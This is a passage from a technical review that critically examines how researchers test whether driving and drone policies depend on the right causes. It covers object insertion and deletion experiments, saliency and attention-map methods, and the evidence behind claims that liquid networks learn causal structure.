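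They then briefly retrained the part of this version that produces the path, using edited images paired with braking plans. A third of the training examples instead showed an object beside the path and kept the original plan, so that the network would not learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. The share of safe plans in the unedited images rose to 54.2%. The policy also braked for inserted animals, which it had never seen in training, and its NAVSIM score barely changed (86.2 before, 86.0 after). The part of the network that processes images did not change, so it must already have captured much of the information needed to brake.

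ReCogDrive's earlier training had weakened this response. Over three stages of training, its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8, while its gain from seeing a stationary car at low speed fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 to 3.3. The first drop could partly reflect a change in the network, but the second happened while training directly rewarded the NAVSIM score.

### When the written reasoning changes but the plan does not

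Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into images given to the Alpamayo models, which write an explanation before planning. The explanation usually changed to slowing or stopping and mentioned the person, but most of the plans still led to a collision. When the team swapped the explanations for the original and edited scenes, having the obstacle in the images improved safety more than having the explanation that called for a stop.

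*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports the same mismatch after removals. When a removal succeeded, the model's new explanation never cited the missing object, but the planned path did not always follow that explanation. Five people had rated three removal tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which also removed shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, while the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The team still discarded some of ObjectClear's edits, such as one that erased a car but left its red taillight glow.

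In unedited scenes where the explanation named a direction, Alpamayo-1.5's path went to that side in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance, while AutoVLA's did so in 66 of 74. But AutoVLA reacted only weakly to inserted pedestrians, which shows that a policy's path can match its explanation and still be unsafe.

Senna, another model that Cercola and colleagues tested, states its driving decision in words. It chose to slow or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not there was a stopped vehicle ahead, although it often described the vehicle.

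Random variation can also look like a response to an edit. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, erased objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes images, producing 3,062 edited versions, and ranked the objects by how much each removal changed the path planned by Alpamayo 1. They repeated this with three random seeds. Only about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there across seeds, and in one scene a tennis racket ranked first. The team had blanked every camera but the front one and supplied a single still image, so the model's input was unusual. These results are a better reason to repeat each query several times than to conclude that Alpamayo 1 normally relies on objects like the tennis racket.

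### Deleting road users who should not matter

A policy can also react to people and vehicles it should ignore. CausalAgents, a benchmark by Roelofs and colleagues, tests forecasting networks for this. Each network receives a list of road users and a map, and predicts six possible paths for the self-driving car over the next 8 seconds. Labelers marked the road users that influenced the car, and the researchers deleted every road user that no labeler had marked. The correct path should stay the same after the deletion, and editing a list doesn't leave the smears that erasing someone from an image can.

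The average error hardly changed. For a network called MultiPath++, it rose from 0.376 to 0.395 meters. Larger changes in individual scenes partly canceled out, since predictions improved in 43% of scenes. The error in a single scene rose or fell by 0.141 meters on average, which is 38% of the original error. For the other networks, the change was 25% to 35%.

Part of the effect may come from how empty the edited scenes are, since the edits remove 87% of road users on average. When the team deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by an average of 0.051 meters across the networks, compared with 0.145 meters when they deleted the relevant ones, so the networks depend more on relevant road users. Some predictions left the road after the deletions, which suggests that the networks had used other vehicles to infer where the road was, even though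 they had a map. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one network's sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.183 meters and lowered its error.

Later work tries to build this selectivity into the network. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) trains a forecaster to estimate which road users influence one another and suppress the rest, then tests it on the CausalAgents deletions. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) measures influence with Shapley values, which average a road user's effect over different combinations of the others. This helps detect the influence of redundant obstacles, which removing one road user at a time misses.

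Guo and colleagues deleted detected road users from the SparseDrive planner by zeroing their features. Relevant road users influenced the plan far more than irrelevant ones, but deleting a relevant one still changed the plan by only about 5% on average.

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) used the CausalAgents labels in closed loop to test learned traffic simulators, which developers hope to use to train driving policies. The self-driving car followed its recorded path while one of these simulators, TrafficBots V1.5, controlled all other road users. The simulator's realism score changed by 0.042 on average for the road users that influenced the car, compared with 0.025 for the standard set. In one scene, the self-driving car stopped for a yellow light and the simulated car behind ran into it. A policy trained on such collisions could learn that stopping at intersections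 is dangerous.

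## How are saliency and attention maps computed, and what do they measure?

Several calculations can produce a map meant to show which image regions mattered to a policy. Some measure how the policy's output changes when the image changes, while others only combine values from inside the network without measuring any effect on the output.

### Gradients: the effect of a tiny change

Close to any given image I₀, a network's output S is roughly a linear function of the pixel values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use this to rank the pixels:

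S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The list w has one entry for each pixel and color channel, which gives the rate at which the output changes with that value. The map shows the size of this rate, ignoring its sign, for the color channel where it is largest:

M_ij = max_c |w_ijc|

For a driving policy, S could be the steering angle. The brightest pixels are then those where a tiny change of color would alter the steering most. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, so the map reflects every layer between the image and the output.

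Changing an input slightly can have a very different effect from removing it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Suppose x is the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian and f is the braking force. At x = 2 the policy brakes fully, and without the evidence (x = 0) it would not brake at all. But the evidence at x = 2 is so strong that slightly more or less of it makes no difference to the braking, so the gradient is 0 and the pedestrian would be dark on a gradient map.

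Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the difference between braking and not braking. The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the two outputs, but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero, so a pedestrian in black clothes would hardly show up, however strongly the policy reacted.

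### Perturbation: the effect of hiding a region

Another approach is to hide part of the image and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted the idea to policies that play video games. They point out that a gray square adds a color and edges of its own, so they blur the region instead:

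Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the frame, and M is a mask that is strongest at position (i, j) and fades with distance. The score of that position is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I′ is the frame with the blur and π lists the policy's scores for the possible actions, before the network converts them into probabilities. The map shows how much the policy's output changes when it loses the detail around each position. With one position every 5 pixels, a screen of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 extra runs.

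The result depends on how much the blur removes. In the braking example, weakening the evidence from 2 to 1.2 changes nothing, but removing it releases the brake. The result also depends on memory, because these policies remembered earlier frames and the blur affected only the current one. In Pong, the maps barely highlighted the ball while the policy was lining up its winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the policy had memorized a sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. It might also have remembered the ball from earlier frames.

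They tested the method on policies with a planted shortcut. They trained networks to predict an expert's actions while pixels at the top of the screen indicated the expert's most likely action, much like the brake light. Control networks saw random pixels there. Both kinds played at least as well as humans, and the team could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. The team also showed 31 students videos of one policy of each kind. Without the maps, 35.5% judged the control policy more robust, and with them 58.1% did. This is good evidence that blurring can expose a strong cue in a fixed place, but weaker evidence that it can expose cues that move, cover a large area or matter only in combination with others.

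### VisualBackProp: where the convolutional layers are active

NVIDIA engineers wanted a map they could watch while a car was driving, so they could not run the network hundreds of extra times per frame. Their networks used convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers called activations that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. Deeper layers have coarser grids and respond to more complex patterns. After the last convolutional layer, a few fully connected layers turn the activations into a steering command.

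The method of Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, uses the activations that the network has already computed:

1. Average the feature maps within each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, using a filter whose weights are all 1.
3. Multiply the two grids position by position.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply it by the next grid, and continue in this way back to the size of the image.
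5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the deepest layer has two 2 by 2 feature maps, one with rows (6, 0) and (2, 0) and the other with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Their average has rows (4, 1) and (1, 0). If the filter's positions don't overlap, enlarging this average copies each number into a 2 by 2 block. The previous layer's averaged grid is 4 by 4, the same size as the image in this example.

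| Row | Deep grid, enlarged | Earlier grid | Product | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0, 12, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0.17 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0, 12, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0.17 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0, 5 | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0.08, 0.17, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 5 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0.17, 0, 0 |

The second column might be a lane marking, and its upper half comes out bright. The strongest activations in the earlier grid, the two 5s at the lower right, disappear because the deep grid is zero there. The deep layer determines which regions remain, and the earlier layer adds detail within them. Bojarski and colleagues assume that deeper layers contain progressively less information that is irrelevant to the output.

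None of VisualBackProp's five steps uses the weights of the fully connected layers. Suppose three cars have the same convolutional layers but different controllers after them. One steers left in proportion to the top-left activation, another steers right in proportion to it, and the third always steers straight ahead. Their VisualBackProp maps would be identical for the same image. A bright region shows that the convolutional layers responded strongly there, but not whether or how the controller uses that response.

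The mathematical argument for the method stops at the same point. Bojarski and colleagues define the contribution of a pixel X to the last convolutional layer by following every path P through the network, and they compare it with what VisualBackProp computes:

contribution: γ(X) Σ_P Π_e w_e a_e / (a_e + b_e)

VisualBackProp: c γ(X) Σ_P Π_e a_e

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value, c is a constant, and each connection e on a path has a filter weight w, an activation a and a bias b. VisualBackProp leaves out the factor w/(a + b). The team argues that this omission matters little when the filters are small. But filter weights can be negative, while activations after a ReLU cannot, so without the weights the map does not distinguish a pixel that suppresses a feature from one that supports it.

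In the method's favor, training adjusts the convolutional layers and the controller together, so features that don't help with steering are unlikely to develop. But some may persist. In the robot-arm experiments by Gerigk and colleagues, the visual features still encoded the camera angle after the policy had stopped acting on it.

Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, ran into this problem with an electric wheelchair trained by behavioral cloning. They also found that a few very large activations can dominate the map. Their version rescales every layer to between 0 and 1 and continues back through the fully connected layers, treating the largest 10% of the weights as 1 and the rest as 0. This partly accounts for the controller but discards the exact size of each weight.

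Using gradients is another way to include the controller. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also adds up feature maps, but weights each one by how strongly the planned waypoints respond to it on average, so two cars with different controllers would generally get different saliency maps.

VisualBackProp's advantage is speed. It took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through every layer. The two methods produced similar-looking maps, but according to the paper, no standard measure of a map's quality existed. Chahine and colleagues later used VisualBackProp on their drone networks.

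### Shifting what the map highlights

A map that leaves out the controller can still be right about a particular network. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) tested this for PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network. PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and it was trained on camera images paired with a human driver's steering. Its maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the cars parked along the side.

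The team divided each image into a salient part and a background. The salient part contained every pixel above a threshold on the map, plus a 30-pixel margin, because activations in deep layers depend on a wide area of the image. The team then moved one part sideways while the other stayed in place, and recorded the median change in PilotNet's steering command over 200 images.

Shifting the enlarged salient regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The test measures the steering command, so it covers the fully connected layers that the map leaves out. The enlarged salient regions therefore contained most of what determined PilotNet's response to a sideways shift in those images.

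Unnatural images are a limited problem for this test. Moving the salient regions leaves a visible break along their border, but moving the background leaves a break along the same border and changed PilotNet's steering much less. The break is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect of moving the salient regions. Moving the whole image produces a view like that from a car off-center in its lane, and PilotNet's training data included simulated views of this kind.

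The margin is a bigger concern because adding 30 pixels on every side turns even a single bright pixel into a region about 60 pixels across. The team chose the margin by experiment, and the paper doesn't report how much of the image the salient part covered. If it included most of the road, a rather inaccurate map could have passed the test. Moving randomly chosen regions of the same size would have shown how much the map itself contributed.

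The shift test also moved all the salient regions together, so it can't show whether PilotNet followed the lane markings, the parked cars or both. It supports the claim that steering depended on the highlighted regions as a group, which is narrower than Bojarski and colleagues' conclusion that PilotNet learned features that make sense to a human. A row of parked cars is a useful sign of the road's edge in the training data, but one badly parked car can mislead a policy that relies on it.

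### Attention weights and attention rollout

Many newer policies are transformers in which tokens represent patches of the image. In each layer, every token takes in information from the others in proportion to attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Plotting the weights that the action-producing token gives to each patch produces an attention map with little extra computation. But after the first layer, the token for a patch of road also contains information from other patches, so a large weight on that token is not a weight on the road alone.

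Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, keep track of this mixing with a method called attention rollout. Each layer usually has several sets of attention weights, called heads, which they average into a matrix W. They then compute

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

and multiply these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

R = A_L ⋯ A_2 A_1

The identity matrix I accounts for the information a token retains, since each layer adds its result to the token's old value.

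Suppose a policy has two layers and three tokens, which represent the action, a pedestrian and the road. In the first layer, the road token puts an attention weight of 0.8 on the pedestrian token and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the action token puts 0.2 on the pedestrian token and 0.8 on the road token. A map of the last layer's weights would make the policy appear to attend mostly to the road.

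| Information received | From action | From pedestrian | From road |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the road token in layer 1, after adding I | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| By the action token in layer 2, after adding I | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| By the action token over both layers (rollout) | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Rollout gives the pedestrian a score of 0.26, of which the action token receives 0.1 directly and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through the road token. The road scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, slightly less than the pedestrian.

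Rollout estimates which inputs the information in a token came from, assuming that attention weights alone determine how information mixes. A real transformer also transforms the information each token passes on and processes every token further between attention steps. If such a transformation reduced the pedestrian's contribution to zero, the score would still be 0.26. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for propagation within the rollout calculation, which can differ from what happens in the network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout gives the same map for every output. A policy that read both steering and speed from a single action token would have one map for both.

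To test how well the scores match what the output depends on, Abnar and Zuidema blanked out one word at a time in 2,000 sentences given to a small language model. For the last layer, the effect of blanking a word had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with the raw weights. Rollout's correlation with gradients was 0.54 for this model but 0.13 for a pretrained model that classified movie reviews. Rollout can therefore be clearly better than raw weights and still be a poor guide to what a particular network's output depends on.

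Researchers now compute attention maps for robot policies. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) traces attention from a vision-language-action model's action tokens through 18 layers to 256 image patches, and uses the resulting map to choose which part of the image to crop. A map can be good enough for choosing a crop even if it doesn't accurately explain why the robot moved.

A driving policy can attend strongly to parts of an image that it barely depends on. In *Discrete-WAM* (2026), the policy's averaged attention weights were high on lanes, vehicles and traffic signs, but also on the sky. Masking the top third of the front camera image raised the average error of the planned path only from 0.770 to 0.772 meters. The paper suggests that the sky patches mainly absorb spare attention, which has to go somewhere because the weights add up to 1.

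The same experiment casts doubt on the parts of the map that look more sensible. With only the top third of the front image left, the error was still just 0.780 meters. The team calls the lower part of the image essential, but a difference of 1 centimeter hardly supports that. By this measure, the lanes and vehicles in the front image mattered little more than the sky. The policy still had its side cameras and data on the car's own motion, and open-loop error can stay low even when the policy can't see the traffic.

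### Masking what the policy attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built such a check into the map itself. Their steering network was not a transformer. Its convolutional layers described the image at 200 positions, and an attention component gave each position i a weight

α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where s_i is a score that the network computes from the features at that position and its memory of earlier frames. The network multiplies the features by these weights before it predicts the steering, so the weights are part of the policy and not a later estimate. A position with a weight near zero passes on almost nothing.

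A high attention weight means only that the features pass to the next stage, which may not use them. Kim and Canny therefore sampled 500 random points in proportion to attention and grouped nearby points into blobs. For each blob, they set its pixels to zero, ran the network again and compared its prediction with the human driver's steering. They kept the blob on the map if the error rose.

The table compares two networks without attention and three settings of the attention network. It lists the average steering error on test recordings, in degrees, and the share of blobs discarded.

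| Recordings | Error without attention | Error with attention | Blobs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 and 2.58 | 2.44 to 2.56 | 62% |
| Hyundai research center | 1.27 and 1.57 | 1.18 to 1.25 | 58% |
| Udacity | 4.12 and 4.15 | 4.15 to 4.19 | not reported |

Adding attention reduced accuracy on recordings slightly or not at all, but accuracy on recordings does not measure closed-loop driving performance. The last column shows that well over half of the regions that drew attention failed the test, so most bright patches on this network's unfiltered map were poor guides to what its accuracy depended on.

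But the test keeps only regions that make the policy more accurate, and a region can influence the steering without doing so. Suppose the human steered by 2 degrees and the policy predicts 5 because of a shadow. Masking the shadow changes the prediction to 2 degrees and removes the error, so the test drops the shadow from the map even though it caused the mistake. A developer looking for shortcuts would want to see that region. The map would include it if the test recorded any change in the prediction, whether the error grew or shrank.

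Masking one blob at a time also misses redundant cues, such as two lane markings when either is enough to steer by. Some of the discarded 62% could therefore be regions the policy used.

### What a black patch adds

The opposite error is also possible, because a policy can react to the black shape itself when part of the road is covered. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and ran a convolutional classifier on the results. The classifier began to output labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "maze", which fit the pattern of squares better than the original photograph. Its labels changed quickly even when the team covered the least important squares first. In a test that covers the regions ranked most important and checks whether the label changes, randomly chosen regions did about as well as those picked by a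 standard explanation method.

Kim and Canny masked one connected region at a time instead of many squares, and a steering network can't label a masked image "maze" as a classifier might. But their network could still have responded to the edge of a black patch as if it were the edge of the road. Masking regions that drew little attention would have shown how much a patch raises the error by itself. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some blobs stayed on the map because of the patch itself.

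In a vision transformer, a tester can leave out the tokens for a region, and Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoids the problem. Blacking out the pixels still causes it, even in a transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which covering irrelevant areas changed a transformer's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They correct this by fitting a small adjustment to the network's outputs, so that its predictions on masked images match those on the originals. Other remedies are to fill the gap with plausible content, as Yang and colleagues did when they erased pedestrians, or to retrain the network on masked images. After retraining, masked images are no longer unusual inputs, but the tester is examining a different policy from the one that drives the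 car.

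## Did drones flown by liquid networks learn what the task depends on?

Chahine and colleagues trained drones in the woods, then had them fly to a red chair on a lawn and a patio. From these flights they drew the strong conclusion that one family of policies, liquid networks, can "dynamically capture the true cause and effect of their given task". They say these networks pick out the task from the images and drop irrelevant features such as the trees, and that no other kind of network they tested was as robust. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) takes up the idea, listing continuous-time networks, the class that includes liquid networks, among designs that let a navigation policy reason about causes as well as correlations.

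The claim rests partly on a mathematical argument about the networks' equations and partly on test flights, which are the stronger evidence.

### How a liquid network works

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information from earlier images to later ones. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), updates this state in steps, once per image. In a liquid network, the state changes continuously. The original version, the liquid time-constant (LTC) network, follows the equation

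dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] ⊙ x + f(x, I) ⊙ A

Here x is the hidden state, I is the input, and f is a small neural network. τ and A are learned during training and then stay fixed.

In a neuron with τ = 1 second and A = 1, a weak input that gives f = 0.25 moves the state toward 0.2 with a time constant of 0.8 seconds, the time needed to cover about 63% of the distance. A strong input that gives f = 4 moves the state toward 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so the neuron reacts faster to the strong input. "Liquid" refers to this variable time constant.

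A neural circuit policy (NCP) arranges LTC neurons in four sparsely connected layers, modeled on the nervous system of a small worm. Running one requires a numerical solver for the equation, which is slow. The closed-form continuous-time (CfC) network avoids the solver by using an approximate solution:

x(t) = σ(−f t) ⊙ g + [1 − σ(−f t)] ⊙ h

In this formula, f, g and h are small networks that take the state and the input, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The new state is a blend of g and h, and the elapsed time t shifts the blend from one to the other.

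All of these networks receive the camera image indirectly. In the drones, convolutional layers first reduce each image to 128 numbers, which are the input I.

### What the causality proof covers

Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, argue that LTC networks are dynamic causal models. Neuroscientists use such models to estimate how brain regions influence one another. A simple one has the form

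dx/dt = (A + I B) x + C I

where x is the activity of the regions and I is an outside input, such as a flash of light. The matrix A (unrelated to the A in the LTC equation) holds the fixed influences between regions, B determines how the input alters those influences, and C is the input's direct effect on each region.

Vorbach and colleagues first prove that the LTC equation has exactly one solution from any starting state, provided that f does not change too abruptly. They then differentiate the equation to find the terms that correspond to B and C, and show that both depend on the network's weights. They conclude that an LTC network can account for interventions on its internal couplings and interventions from outside.

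In this proof, an intervention is a change in the numbers that enter the recurrent part of the network, while in a driving or flying test it is a change in the scene, such as removing the chair. The proof doesn't connect the two, because it sets no condition on what the 128 numbers represent. It holds even for an untrained network with random weights. It would apply equally to an LTC network that steered toward trees and one that steered toward the chair.

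The proof also separates liquid networks from LSTMs less sharply than the paper suggests. Its main contrast is with a continuous-time network whose equation has no input term at all. An LSTM does have one. In a review of both families, Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, give the update of an LSTM's memory as

C_t = f_t ⊙ C_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ C̃_t

where f_t, i_t and C̃_t all depend on the current input. The input thus changes how much of the old memory persists, much as B does, and also adds new content directly, much as C does. An LSTM works in steps and so is not a dynamic causal model in the strict sense, but it has counterparts to both of the terms that the proof singles out.

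The recurrent part could still influence which image features a policy learns, because the gradients that train the convolutional layers pass through it. Chahine and colleagues also make this argument. It is reasonable, but only experiments can confirm it.

Vorbach and colleagues ran such an experiment in a simulator, where a drone had to reach a red cube less than 25 meters away. The NCP succeeded in 48% of 50 flights, the LSTM in 24% and the ODE-RNN, a continuous-time network without liquid neurons, in 18%. In one of the two simulated landscapes, the NCP and the ODE-RNN had the same error on recorded flights, so error on recordings again didn't reveal a large difference in flight. But the CT-GRU, another continuous-time network without liquid neurons, succeeded in 40%, four fewer flights than the NCP, and that difference could easily be chance.

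### What the real drones learned from

In the 2023 study, a human pilot flew a drone between targets in the woods in summer, fall and winter. Chahine and colleagues cut the recordings into single approaches to a target and used behavioral cloning to train six networks to turn camera images into velocity commands. They then fine-tuned the networks on approaches to one target, a red camping chair. Each network had convolutional layers of the same design, followed by an LSTM, an NCP, a CfC network, an ODE-RNN, a GRU-ODE (also a continuous-time network) or a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters across a stretch of time.

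The paper names two conditions for causal understanding. First, a network should avoid the copycat problem, which is flying forward merely because recent images show that the drone is already moving forward. Second, the drone's motion should depend on the target and not on anything else that happens to correlate with the pilot's commands. The team reports that almost all the networks met the first condition once the training data were varied enough, but that they differed on the second.

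To vary the data, the team randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and color saturation and added noise. They also simulated approaches to a target by repeatedly cropping a single photograph so that the target seemed to drift to the center and grow. They used a formula to calculate the commands for these sequences. For example, the turning command was 0.01 times the target's horizontal distance from the center in pixels, so a chair 50 pixels off-center produced a command of 0.5. The sequences increased the training data by a factor of more than 2.5.

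Chahine and colleagues stress that the networks received no guidance about what the object or the task was. This is hard to accept because the formula for the artificial sequences needs the target's location in each photograph, and the turning command depends on nothing else in the scene. Like the remedies for causal confusion that use task labels or markers, these sequences add knowledge that the pilot's recordings don't contain. The team used the same procedure for all six networks, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may partly explain why any of them worked in a new place.

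### Forty flights at each site

Each flight began about 10 meters from the chair. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 meters and kept the chair centered for 10 seconds. The alternative woods site was a neighboring spot with a different background. On the patio, the team also placed other chairs, some of them red. The table shows the percentage of successful flights out of 40 for each network at each site.

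| Network | Training woods | Alternative woods | Urban lawn | Urban patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| NCP (liquid) | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| TCN | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CfC network and the LSTM did about equally well in both woods, so the LSTM had learned to fly to the chair there. On the patio, the CfC network succeeded in 27 flights and the LSTM in 11. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates, roughly 52% to 80% and 16% to 43%, don't overlap, so luck in individual flights is unlikely to explain the gap.

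The NCP's results are weaker. It succeeded in 23 flights on the lawn, two fewer than the LSTM, and in 21 on the patio, where the interval for its success rate, about 37% to 67%, overlaps the LSTM's. The paper's claim that only liquid networks are this robust therefore fits the CfC network much better than the NCP.

The confidence intervals cover only chance variation between flights. For each architecture, the team tried up to 40 settings and used the one with the lowest loss for "the final tested model". This wording implies that a single trained network made all the flights for its architecture. A second CfC network, trained from different random weights, might have done much better or worse. Gerigk and colleagues found differences that large between three training runs of the robot-arm policy π0.5.

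The selection method could also affect the results, because choosing the network with the lowest loss on recordings can favor one that relies on a shortcut. Some architectures may be more prone to this than others. Supporting a claim about architectures would require training several networks of each kind and counting each network, rather than each flight, as one observation.

### Moving, turning and hiding the chair

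The team varied the chair as well as the site. From 20 meters, twice the usual starting distance, the CfC network succeeded in 9 of 10 flights, the NCP in 5 and the LSTM in none. From 30 meters, the CfC network succeeded in two flights and the NCP in one. These flights took place in the training woods with the chair in shade, so they mainly tested whether a network could find a small, dim target. They don't show whether it had relied on the background.

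On the lawn, the team turned the chair and then covered half of it with a black curtain. The paper reports the results as losses relative to the upright chair, which work out to success rates of roughly 80% for the CfC network, 35% for the NCP and 31% for the LSTM when the chair was turned by 90 degrees. With half the chair covered, the LSTM fell to about 25% and the CfC network to about 60%, while the NCP did slightly better than before. Success with a turned chair shows that a network doesn't need the front view, but a network that flew toward any large red object would also pass this test.

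In one test, the drone had to visit three target chairs in a row among decoys that included a blue bin, a yellow chair and two red chairs of a different build. The CfC network completed 14 of 20 runs, and the LSTM completed 6. The CfC network probably did not rely on redness alone, since it so often found all three correct chairs. However, a program used each network's saliency map to decide when the drone had reached a target, then took over and flew it upward to look for the next, so a network that steered correctly could still fail if its map was too faint.

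In the test closest to an intervention, the team moved the target between checkpoints 5 meters apart on the lawn, and the CfC drone followed it past an average of 8.8 checkpoints. The lawn didn't move, so the flight path must have depended on the target or on something that moved with it. This is good evidence that the CfC network had learned to fly to the target, although it doesn't show which of the target's properties the network used.

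The LSTM also followed the moving target, for an average of 5.8 checkpoints. Both networks' averages leave out flights in which the drone never began to follow, so they overstate how reliable the networks were. Still, both networks had learned to respond to the target, though they differed in how reliably they flew to it in unfamiliar surroundings.

An offline test would not have shown much of this difference. When the team altered the colors and brightness of recorded frames and measured how much each network's commands changed, the CfC network's changed least, but the LSTM's were among the least changed of the others. This measure is also incomplete, because a network that ignored its camera would give the same commands whatever the frames looked like.

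### What the drones' saliency maps add

Chahine and colleagues also drew saliency maps with VisualBackProp, which combines activations from the convolutional layers. The liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair from the start of the flight, while the other networks' maps were less focused on it. The team takes this as evidence that the liquid part of a network leads the convolutional layers to pick out what matters for the task.

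The team's own observations weaken this evidence. Varying the training images greatly improved the maps of all the networks, so focused maps are not specific to liquid networks. In some flights, the LSTM's map highlighted the chair, but the drone still flew away or headed for a decoy. The team attributes this to the LSTM's recurrent part making poor use of the convolutional layers' output. That may well be right, but VisualBackProp leaves out the recurrent part of a liquid network too, so a map that highlights the chair can't show that the chair controlled the flight.

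Vorbach and colleagues go further and assume that the highlighted region causes the drone's next move, which still needs to be tested. A direct test would erase the chair from recorded frames and compare the velocity commands before and after, as the Check-Up does with pedestrians. It would also erase a patch of background of the same size to measure how much the editing itself changes the commands.

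### Does robust flight require causal knowledge?

Success in many different surroundings may itself prove that a network has causal knowledge, whatever its equations look like. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. In their setting, an agent makes a decision in an environment of causally connected variables and receives a score, called utility. The agent's regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The theorem concerns regret under local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount.

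If an agent has no regret under any of these mixtures, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its utility in almost all decision problems. If its regret is small, its choices yield an approximate causal model that may omit weak causal links, with an error roughly proportional to the regret.

The reconstruction works by finding the point where the agent's best choice changes. Suppose a drone has to turn left or right before it can see the chair, and it scores a point for choosing the chair's side. To find the probability p that the chair is normally on the left, an observer tells the drone that, with probability q, somebody will put the chair on the right, and gradually raises q from zero. A perfect agent keeps choosing left until both sides are equally likely, which happens when (1 − q)p = 0.5. If the drone switches at q = 0.375, p must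 be 0.8. The proof extends this idea to whole networks of variables, including ones the agent can't observe.

The drone experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, but Chahine and colleagues tested only a few sites and a few changes to the target. The CfC network's regret was also substantial. If a success counts as 1 and a good pilot would always succeed, its regret on the patio was 0.325. Richens and Everitt also proved the theorem only for tasks where the agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its utility, whereas in flight each command changes the drone's position and next image. They expect the result to extend to such tasks, because this restriction mainly simplifies their proofs.

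They also expect that an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change must have learned some causal relations, but not all. This is a reasonable way to view the CfC drone. It coped with the loss of the trees and with a moving target, so its commands must reflect something about where the target is, but its flights are not evidence that it understands the task in general.

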